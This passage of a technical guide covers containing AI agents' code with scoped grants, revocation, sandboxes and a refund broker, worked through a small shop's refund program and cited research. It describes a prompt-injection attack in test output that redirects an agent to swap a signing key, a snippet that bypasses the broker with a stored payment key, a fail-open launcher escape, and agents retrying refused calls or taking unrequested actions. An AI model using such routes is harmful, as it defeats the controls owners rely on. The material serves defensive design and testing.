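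A new version doesn't always require a new approval. Trusted code can compare the permissions it requests with those in the old grant. Progent does this with an SMT solver, software that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver checks whether there is a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If there is none, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval, as only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo did.

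The shop's grants are simple enough to compare field by field:

| New request | Comparison | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Same permissions, new code | Equal | Automatic |
| Limit of 50 euros instead of 100 | Narrower | Automatic |
| Expiry at 20:00 instead of 18:00 | Wider | Ask |
| Refund as a gift card instead of to the original card | Removes one permission and adds another | Ask |

Reusing an approval for new code is reasonable only if the approval never depended on the old code. The shop approved the worst outcome that any refund program could cause under this grant, and rewriting the program doesn't change that outcome. But if someone tested the old calculation, they have to test the new one too. The order's running total carries over to the new version.

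### Adding a receipt by email

The clerk now wants the customer to get a receipt, so the agent rewrites the program and requests `sendEmail(to, subject, body)`. With this function, the program could send anything to anyone. Noyan's rule against combining database access with external email would block it.

A developer instead adds a narrower operation, `sendReceipt()`, which takes no input from the program. The grant changes as follows:

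```diff
-program: sha256:9f2c...07e1
+program: sha256:41d7...b36a
 operations:
+  sendReceipt:
+    to: address in the customer's account
+    text: receipt template 2
+    max_emails: 1
+    opens_on: refund_complete
+    closes_on: receipt_sent
```

The other three operations still close when the refund is complete. Whoever maintains the refund template has to answer only one new question:

`Also email one refund receipt to customer 2081?`

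The trusted code still has to check the whole grant, because the danger of letting a program send email depends on what else it can read. Rules that forbid combinations of permissions also need this level of detail. Noyan acknowledges that a ban on combining database reads with web requests would disrupt companies that legitimately send data from their databases to their own internal services. The shop can safely make an exception for `sendReceipt`, because the broker chooses both the text and the recipient.

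### Permissions that outlive their purpose

The program finished the calculation long ago, but it can still read the order while it waits for the manager. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) uses the title phrase for a temporary permission that remains available after the subtask that justified it has ended. The problem is worse in long-lived applications. A program that gets permission to email customers about a product recall may still have that permission a year later.

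Santos-Grueiro built PORTICO, a system that withdraws such permissions from coding agents. In one example, an agent adds a timeout setting to a project's API file and also needs to edit a second file, which handles serialization. PORTICO controls its access in four steps:

1. A contract written in advance lists the agent's initial permissions, those it may request later, the events that end them, and what it may never do.
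2. The agent requests access to the second file. If a rule in the contract matches, PORTICO creates handles, which are references to that file valid only for this grant.
3. The agent uses the handles to read and edit the file.
4. When the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handles. The agent may remember the file's name, but it can't open the file without a new grant.

Only a trusted event, such as a test that PORTICO ran itself or a decision by an authenticated person, can end or renew a grant. If the agent writes that it has finished the subtask, the grant does not change.

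To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both versions completed all ten runs of one test. When the agent then tried to read the file again, PORTICO refused every time and the other version allowed it every time. In six cases where a script tried to write to a file through an old handle, PORTICO blocked every write and the other version allowed them all. These results follow largely from the systems' designs, so they confirm that revocation works but don't show how often agents misuse old permissions.

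Agents complete fewer tasks when their permissions can be revoked. On ordinary coding tasks, they completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 with a fixed allowlist. When they couldn't request additional permissions, they completed only 21%. In a test on real software projects, they completed 31 of 42 runs with PORTICO and all 42 without revocation. Some contracts ended a permission too early, and others gave the agent no way to get it back.

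The shop can choose its closing event more easily, because the broker knows when it has paid the full amount. The broker has to confirm that the grant is still open in the same uninterrupted step as the payment. Otherwise a refund that passed the check just before the grant closed could go out afterwards. (TACIT's blocks also end a permission at a fixed point in the code, but the shop's closing event happens outside the program.)

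Revocation doesn't erase what the agent has already read, so the prices from order 4417 may remain in its conversation. A saved copy of a program could also bring an old permission back. When Zhang's runtime makes a new process from a saved one, it checks the saved permissions against the current ones and removes any that are revoked or expired.

### Passing part of the grant to another agent

Suppose the agent asks a second agent to check the calculation. The second agent needs to read the order but not to pay anyone, so `may_delegate` contains only `readOrder`. The second agent's grant must stay within the first agent's in every respect, including the order, the fields and the expiry time. It can't cover order 4418 or last beyond 18:00.

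Zhang's runtime enforces the same principle, so an agent can pass on its permissions unchanged or narrower, but not wider. It also counts what an agent consumes, such as model calls and processor time, against every agent above it in the chain. The shop's refund limit works similarly, because the broker keeps one total per order across all agents.

When a grant closes, any grant narrowed from it must close too. This takes extra work with macaroons, because a holder can narrow one without contacting the service that issued it. The service therefore has to check on every use that the original grant is still open.

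A narrow grant doesn't limit what the second agent can persuade the first one to do. If the second agent reports that the shop still owes the customer 50 euros, the first may believe it and request the payment. `checkAmount` would reject a refund that the shop's records don't support.

### Measuring over-granting

After a grant has closed, the broker's log shows which permissions the program used. A simple measure of over-granting is:

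`over-granting = unused permissions / granted permissions`

With the receipt added, the refund program has four operations. To refund 162 euros, it reads the order, asks the manager, pays through the approved refund and sends the receipt. It never calls `refund`, so one of the four operations goes unused and over-granting is 25%. To refund 54 euros, it calls `refund` but not `askManager`, so over-granting is again 25%.

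The measure penalises permissions that are rarely used but necessary. If the shop handles 200 refunds a day and ten are above 100 euros, `askManager` goes unused in the other 190. Removing it would reduce over-granting in those 190 runs to zero, but the program could no longer complete the ten larger refunds. The shop should also count the tasks that fail because a permission is missing.

The measure also doesn't account for how much each permission allows. A program that holds only `runQuery` and uses it once scores 0%, even though it could have read the entire database. Noyan therefore also reports a score in which unnecessary high-risk permissions count three times as much as low-risk ones. *FORTIS* (2026) measures the share of tasks in which an agent chose more privilege than the task required, but someone must first determine the minimum for each task.

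*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* suggests measuring "authority-time", which also accounts for how long an agent holds elevated permissions. If the refund is complete at 15:00, the program has held `refund` for 90 minutes. Without the closing event, the program would have held it until 18:00, or 270 minutes, but over-granting would still be 25%.

The shop can reduce authority-time for a rare permission without removing it from the template. For example, `askManager` could stay closed until the program calculates a refund above its limit. Before the shop removes an operation, it can test the change in what Noyan calls observe-only mode. The program keeps its old permissions, and the system records every call that the narrower grant would have blocked. A month of records would probably be enough for refunds, but not for a program that also handles the annual stocktake.

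## Combining the two layers and testing them

The broker refuses to refund more than 100 euros on order 4417 without a manager's approval. But the rule is a few lines of code inside one function, and it works only if the program has to call that function. Suppose the program runs in the clerk's account, where an old settings file contains the payment key. It can then skip the broker:

```python
key = open("/home/clerk/.payments/key").read()
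requests.post("https://payments.example/refunds",
              headers={"Authorization": key},
              json={"order": 4417, "cents": 16200})
```

An agent could write this without hostile intent. It may have copied the lines from an old script or tried them after the broker refused its first request.

Sealing the process closes this route because the program can't open the file or reach the host. But the program can't pay the customer either, so it needs an outside connection, and the shop's control over refunds depends on where that connection leads. InfoQ (2026) points out that every service a sandbox permits becomes part of the agent's attack surface. An agent doesn't need access to the whole internet if it can find an unintended path through an approved service. The safest arrangement is therefore to allow only one connection, to the broker.

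### One exit, to the broker

In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Marc Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends this design for agents in the cloud. The agent runs in an isolated environment that can send network traffic only to a gateway, which provides the agent's tools and checks each call against fixed rules. Brooker wants these checks outside the agent because the flexibility people use agents for also makes it hard to guarantee what they will try. With a fixed rule at the gateway, the shop can work out the largest possible refund without knowing about the latest prompt injection.

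His example of such a rule allows one refund per order, up to the purchase price. The policy he prints is simpler. Written in Cedar, Amazon's policy language, it lets an agent named `refund-agent` refund any amount below 500. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, standard Cedar policies consider only the current request, so two refunds of 400 on the same order would both pass. The refund tool or a more powerful policy would have to enforce the limit of one refund per order. That limit would be too strict for the example shop, where the customer may return the third item next week.

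The shop can build the same arrangement on one Linux server:

```
bwrap --unshare-all --clearenv \
  --ro-bind /usr /usr --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
  --ro-bind refund.py /refund.py \
  --bind /run/broker/refund-4417-a.sock /broker.sock \
  /usr/bin/python3 /refund.py
```

As in the sandbox for calculations, the program has no network. The `--bind` line adds the exit, a Unix socket, which is a special file that processes on the same machine can use to exchange messages. A refund then proceeds like this:

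1. The broker reads the grant and creates a socket for that grant alone.
2. The launcher checks the program's hash and starts the sandbox with the socket inside.
3. The program calculates the refund and sends requests such as `{"operation": "refund", "cents": 5400}`.
4. The broker checks each request against the grant `refund-4417-a`, then carries it out or returns an error.
5. When the grant closes, the broker closes the connection and deletes the socket.

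The request contains no order number or password, because the broker identifies the grant by the socket the request arrives on. The socket therefore works as a capability. The operating system keeps the program from reaching any other grant's socket, and the broker determines what this one permits in the shop.

The broker should run under its own account. If the program escaped the sandbox through a flaw, it would then gain the clerk's rights but not the broker's payment key. This helps only if the clerk's account contains no usable key, so the shop also has to cancel the one in her old settings file. Because the broker reads messages from unreviewed code, it should reject any messages that are too long or contain unknown fields.

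The restrictions on a process can come from the programming language instead of the kernel. Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch* (2026) describes Rex, which runs scripts in Rhai, a small language with no built-in access to the operating system. Scripts can open files, start connections or signal processes only through Rex's library, which checks each operation against a Cedar policy before making the system call. Rex suits maintenance work such as reading logs and restarting services. To handle refunds, the shop would have to add a `refund` operation to the library.

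### AWS's Strands Box

AWS's Strands Box, released as a developer preview in October 2026, combines the two layers for agents that run on a developer's own computer. For now it works only on Macs with Apple silicon. It puts the agent in a Seatbelt sandbox and, according to Help Net Security, routes its actions through four checkpoints:

- A shell interpreter runs its commands.
- A Python interpreter runs its scripts.
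- A broker passes on its calls to MCP servers.
- A gateway handles its network traffic.

Strands Shell, a related AWS tool from the Strands Agents project, uses its interpreter as a checkpoint. A shell normally starts `grep` or `curl` as a separate program, which then makes its own system calls. Strands Shell instead has its own built-in versions of these commands and never starts another program, so it can control which files and addresses each command uses.

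All four checkpoints in Strands Box use the same policy engine, which refuses any action it checks unless a rule permits it. They also record events in one shared history, so a rule for one tool can depend on what another tool did earlier. For example, a rule can block outgoing web requests once the agent has read a file from a customer-data folder, whether a shell command or a Python script read it. Another can allow `git push` only after the tests pass. In AWS's demonstration, a rule limits an agent to three Slack posts in ten minutes. A fourth attempt returns an error that names the rule, so the agent can wait instead of looking for another way to post.

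In the shop, such a history could enforce "send a receipt only after the payment", which CaMeL's policies can't express. But the history has to be reliable. If an agent could add "tests passed" to it, the `git push` rule would be useless. According to InfoQ (2026), rules in Dogwood, the policy language of Strands Box, depend on authenticated events, trustworthy timestamps, durable storage and never letting one customer's history reach another customer. AWS says the interpreter it published with the language is for testing, not for authorization in production.

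In the service that AWS documents, a Dogwood rule can use only the history of one policy session. If each run of the refund program had its own session, the total counted toward an order's refund limit would reset with each run. The broker avoids this by storing the total with the order.

Strands Box's configuration file, `box.toml`, can also grant files to the agent directly. The operating system enforces those grants, and the policy engine doesn't record when the agent reads the files. Suppose a developer lists the folder for order 4417 in `box.toml` and writes a rule that blocks web requests after the program reads an order. When the program reads the order, nothing enters the history, so the rule doesn't block the request. For the rule to work, the developer has to leave the folder off the list so that the program reads it through one of the interpreters.

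Brooker concedes that Strands Box has a larger trusted computing base than the alternatives, because users must trust its interpreters and the code that intercepts network protocols. AWS wrote this code in Rust and tested it extensively, but a bug could still let an agent bypass the policy. A coding agent needs these interpreters because nobody can list in advance every ordinary command it will run. The refund program needs no shell, so the kernel can block everything except the socket, and only the broker has to interpret requests.

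Brooker also acknowledges that Dogwood policies can look hard to read, though he says the best coding agents write them well. Hard-to-read policies are awkward for the shop because a person has to understand a rule before approving it, especially if an agent wrote it.

### CapScope: separate rights for each agent

A sandbox usually gives the same rights to everything inside it, which can be too broad when several agents share a task. In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) describe a developer who asks agents to fix a failing test. One agent runs the tests and another edits the source code. An attacker has planted a message in the test output, claiming that a signing key has changed and that the reader should replace it in `src/auth/keys.py`. The new key belongs to the attacker.

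A list of dangerous files probably wouldn't include this one, and the task does require changes to source files. But the agent that reads the test output has no reason to make them. Bouras and colleagues built CapScope to separate the two agents' rights:

1. Before any agent reads the project, a language model receives the user's request and the names of the project's files. It predicts which files and commands the task will need.
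2. Ordinary code checks this prediction and freezes it as the upper limit for the whole task.
3. When one agent gives part of the work to another, the second agent receives only rights within that limit, chosen for its subtask.
4. CapScope checks every tool call against the rights of the agent that made it.

CapScope calls these rights "capabilities", but they are entries in a table outside the model, and agents still refer to files by name. CapScope checks each part of a shell command separately, so permission to run `pytest` doesn't cover `pytest && curl`.

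Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug. They planted a malicious instruction in one of five places: the README, a skill file, a source comment, the test output or AGENTS.md, an instruction file that agents load automatically. They ran each combination of project and location three times under each of four kinds of restriction, for a total of 300 runs, all with the model qwen3.5-flash. They counted an attack as successful if it left its marker on the disk.

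| Restriction | Successful attacks | Bugs fixed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list barely helped because the malicious actions looked like normal work on the project. Such lists are weak even against openly dangerous commands. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes an automated search for ways around 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands. Depending on the type of bypass, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists were fragile.

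CapScope did not make the model harder to fool. In 34 of its 75 runs, an agent still attempted the malicious action, but CapScope blocked it in all but three. All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, which the coordinating agent usually reads. Bouras and colleagues explain that an attack can succeed if a subtask receives more rights than it needs, or if the planted text influences how the coordinating agent describes the subtask.

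The protection also hindered legitimate repairs. Of CapScope's seven failed repairs, two failed because the initial prediction left out permission to edit the source code. In two others, the agent running the tests proposed the right fix, but the workflow didn't pass it to an agent that could make the change. In the last three, the agents fixed the bug but ran out of time. Agents often kept trying after being refused, which partly explains the longer runs. Larger projects would probably need more permissions that are hard to predict, so these results may not carry over to them.

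Bouras and colleagues say that CapScope also needs a process sandbox, because it checks the command that starts a program but not what the program does afterwards. For example, `pytest` loads the project's own code, which may be malicious, and `grep` can read files outside the folders an agent is supposed to read.

For a refund, CapScope would receive the command `python3 refund.py` but not the amount. Its division of rights between agents is still useful to the shop, because an agent that reads customers' comments should not be able to start a refund, and the agent that writes the refund program doesn't need to see the comments.

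No experiment has shown how much protection each layer adds in a system like the shop's. Rashidi found that researchers test isolation and capability models against attackers but almost never compare them on a shared benchmark. The argument for combining the layers therefore depends mainly on what each can check.

### Putting the operations into the operating system

In *AgenticOS*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose putting the permitted operations in the operating system itself. They argue that users authorise tasks, while operating systems grant access to general resources such as files, connections and processes. A compromised agent can combine these resources to do things the user never authorised. They therefore consider sandboxes and tool allowlists in the application layer insufficient.

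In this design, an agent submits a manifest that lists its inputs, outputs, network destinations, tools, and the points where a person must confirm an action. The system then builds an environment that contains only the functions the manifest declares. The agent can't call `open` or `connect`, but it may have `FetchJSON` or `SendMessage`. If the manifest doesn't mention the network, the environment has no network functions. A trusted component checks each call, and a separate gateway holds the keys and communicates with outside services.

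A shared system has advantages over a separate broker for each application. Developers can't forget to add the sandbox or accidentally leave a second way out of it. Every call also passes through the system, so it can detect dangerous combinations, such as reading confidential data, summarising it with a model and sending out the summary. A broker that handles only refunds would miss most of these combinations.

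But `SendMessage` has no rule limiting the size of a refund. A network permission in AgenticOS specifies a domain, a path, a method, a data type and a budget. That is much more precise than a host name, but it doesn't include what the customer paid or whether a manager agreed. To enforce the shop's rule, the operating system would need definitions of an order, a return and a refund.

Zhao and colleagues do let developers add such knowledge by registering a "Skill", an operation that the system offers after analysis, testing and signing. The shop's developers would still have to write a refund Skill, with the same checks as `RefundJob`. It would also have to query the order database, because a refund that an employee makes by hand doesn't pass through the agent's operating system. The broker would therefore move into AgenticOS but still be necessary.

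Zhao and colleagues have also not implemented or tested AgenticOS. Existing software would need changes to run in it, and the extra checks would slow calls down. They also accept that no system can reliably work out what arbitrary code is meant to do, and that people remain responsible for decisions such as transferring money.

The shop can borrow the idea of the manifest without adopting a new operating system. The grant already lists the business operations and the process limits in one record. If trusted code generates both the broker's settings and the `bwrap` command from that record, the two layers can't become inconsistent.

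### Acceptance tests for the refund program

According to Rashidi, every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumes an honest policy author, and none addresses mistakes in writing the policy. Yet a developer can easily mistype a path or leave a test setting switched on. Customers who buy their controls also need ways to test whether those controls work, according to Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, in Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I. Agents* (2026).

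Before the first real refund, the shop should replace the refund program with one that deliberately tries to break the rules. The test needs a copy of the shop's systems and a fake payment service. The hostile program could begin with calls that the sandbox must block:

```python
def must_fail(name, action):
    try:
        action()
    except OSError:
        print("blocked:", name)
    else:
        print("NOT BLOCKED:", name)

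must_fail("clerk's mail", lambda: open("/home/clerk/mail/inbox"))
must_fail("payment service",
          lambda: socket.create_connection(("payments.example", 443), 3))
must_fail("order database",
          lambda: socket.create_connection(("10.0.0.12", 443), 3))
```

The last call uses a numerical address because a connection by name may fail at the name lookup, before the program tries to connect. The shop should also run the same program outside the sandbox on the test system, where all three calls must succeed. If the path to the mail folder is misspelled, for example, the call fails in both runs, so its failure inside the sandbox is not evidence that the sandbox blocked it.

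Next come the calls to the broker. Each row starts with a fresh copy of order 4417, on which the shop owes 162 euros:

| Request | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Refund 100.01 euros | The broker refuses |
| Refund a negative amount, half a cent or no stated amount | The broker refuses |
| Refund 81 euros twice | The broker pays only the first |
| Ask the manager for 180 euros | The broker refuses, and the manager gets no message |
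| Refund 54 euros, with an extra field naming order 4418 | The broker refuses |
| Refund 54 euros after the grant has expired | The broker refuses |
| Ask the manager for 162 euros, get approval and pay twice | The broker pays once |

The last row matters because a broker that refused every request would pass most of the other tests. The shop should take the results from the fake payment service's records, not from what the program prints. Bouras and colleagues checked the disk for the same reason.

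Running ordinary programs by the same agent and reviewing the refused calls is also useful. Rashidi cites a study in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%. Some refused calls will be such actions, and others will show that the template lacks a permission. AWS offers a log-only mode for this kind of trial, similar to Noyan's observe-only mode. Log-only mode blocks nothing, so the shop has to switch to enforcement before it runs the tests above.

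### Dummy secrets and a stopped broker

The shop can test whether secrets can reach the program by planting dummy secrets in the test system. It puts a different random string in each of these places: the clerk's environment variables, her mail, the customer's address, order 4418 and the broker's payment key. The hostile program then searches every file, variable and broker reply it can read. It should find none of the strings, but if it finds one, the shop can tell where the leak started. After an ordinary run, the shop should also search the program's logs and the agent's conversation for the strings.

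This search directly tests a principle that Willison (2026) quotes from Anthropic: credentials that never enter the sandbox can't leak from it, whatever the cause. The search has to include the start-up phase. According to GitLab, its agent platform runs a setup script before the sandbox starts. The script can access the login token of the user who started the job, even if someone else wrote the script. A search that began inside the sandbox would miss that token.

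The tests should also stop the broker at different moments. If the broker stops before the program starts, the socket doesn't exist, and `bwrap` exits with an error. If it stops between two requests, the program should receive an error and have no other way to pay. The launcher must never respond by giving the program a direct connection to the payment service.

The hardest case is a broker that stops after it sends a refund to the payment service but before it receives the reply. The order's total already includes the refund, but the shop doesn't know whether the customer got the money. After restarting, the broker has to check with the payment service before it pays again or releases the amount. The shop can test this by making the fake payment service accept a refund and stopping the broker before the reply arrives. When the program repeats its request, the service's records must still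 show only one refund.

A simpler test is to refund 81 euros, restart the broker and request another 81. If the broker pays the second refund, it kept the total only in memory.

### When the sandbox does not start

A system "fails open" if it carries on without protection when a safeguard breaks, and "fails closed" if it stops. Many systems fail open because their developers don't want a technical problem to interrupt people's work.

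GitLab's Duo agents run on build machines. If their sandbox is missing or lacks the system privileges it needs, the job runs anyway and writes a warning in its log. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* calls this "graceful fallback". The network rules then no longer apply, so the agent can reach any destination the build machine can. An administrator who wrote an allowlist might not notice until someone read the log.

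Administrators can require the sandbox, so that a job fails if the sandbox can't start. But this requirement only checks for a command named `srt`. A project that supplies its own system image or setup script controls which program has that name, so GitLab says the requirement can't guarantee isolation for such projects. GitLab recommends also restricting the network from outside the job, for example with a firewall on the build machine.

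A launcher can introduce the same fault in one line:

```
bwrap [options] python3 /refund.py || python3 refund.py
```

The part after `||` runs whenever the first command fails. The developer may have added it for servers that lack bubblewrap, but it also runs when the program itself exits with an error. A hostile program could therefore escape the sandbox by exiting with an error, because the launcher would rerun it without restrictions.

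The shop can test for this by removing bubblewrap from a test server and, in a separate test, withdrawing the privileges bubblewrap needs. The refund program must not start in either case. The shop should also put a fake `bwrap` that runs programs without restricting them in a folder the agent can write to. The launcher must ignore the fake and use the real one at a fixed path that the agent can't change. A firewall on the server should block the payment service for every account except the broker's, so that even a program that starts unprotected can't reach it.

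Sandboxes have had security flaws, even in widely used products, so the shop should repeat the tests after each update and not treat passing them as proof that a program can't escape.

### Choosing a mix

The two approaches contribute different things to each part of the refund:

| Task | Process restriction | Business operations |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Keeps the code away from files and the network, and limits its time and memory. Can't detect a wrong amount | None needed to calculate. At payment, the broker compares the amount with the shop's records |
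| Data access | Limits files and hosts. Can't distinguish between orders behind the same host | Provides chosen fields of one order. Can't stop the program from reading other files |
| Approval | The manager can approve a connection | The manager can approve one exact refund. The approval means little if the program has another way to pay |

How much of each a program needs depends on how long it runs, what it can change and whom it serves.

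**A one-off script** usually needs only process restriction. For example, to find out which products customers return most often, the shop can export its returns without names or addresses and run the script on that file in a sandbox with no network access. NVIDIA's mandatory limits on network access and file changes suit this case. Building a broker would take much longer than writing the script. If the script has to change something, it can produce a list of proposed changes for a person to review. If it has to move money, it should use the shop's existing refund operations, even if it runs only once.

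**An internal application**, such as a refund tool that clerks use every day, justifies the full joint design. The shop writes and tests the broker once, and every later version of the program uses it. The application's rights should stay within those of the clerk. According to Observer, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, recommends limiting an agent to an employee's own permissions at most, and expects many jobs to need less. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to name the people responsible for their agents and keep records of what the agents do. The shop should start each run in a fresh sandbox, because old code and secrets can accumulate in a reused one.

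**A service with many customers** needs both the joint design and strict separation between customers. For example, if a company lets thousands of shops run refund programs written by their agents, a flaw in a shared kernel could expose one shop's data to another. Each shop should therefore have its own virtual machine. Cloudflare's *Sandbox* describes a product that works this way. The product's virtual machines can't read the agent's storage or credentials, and they have internet access only if the developer allows it.

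The developer still has to choose the boundaries correctly. Cloudflare gives each named agent its own sandbox, where files persist between messages. If the company used one agent named `refunds` for all its customers, their programs would share those files. The broker must also identify the shop from the connection, never from a field in the request, and keep each shop's history and limits separate.

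Large companies often run agents on several clouds, each with its own controls. Van der Hout doubts that the industry has fully solved how to govern agents across clouds. A company can at least keep its refund rule in one broker that all its agents must use. Each cloud then needs its own test that the program can reach outside systems only through the broker, preferably run by someone who didn't build the system.
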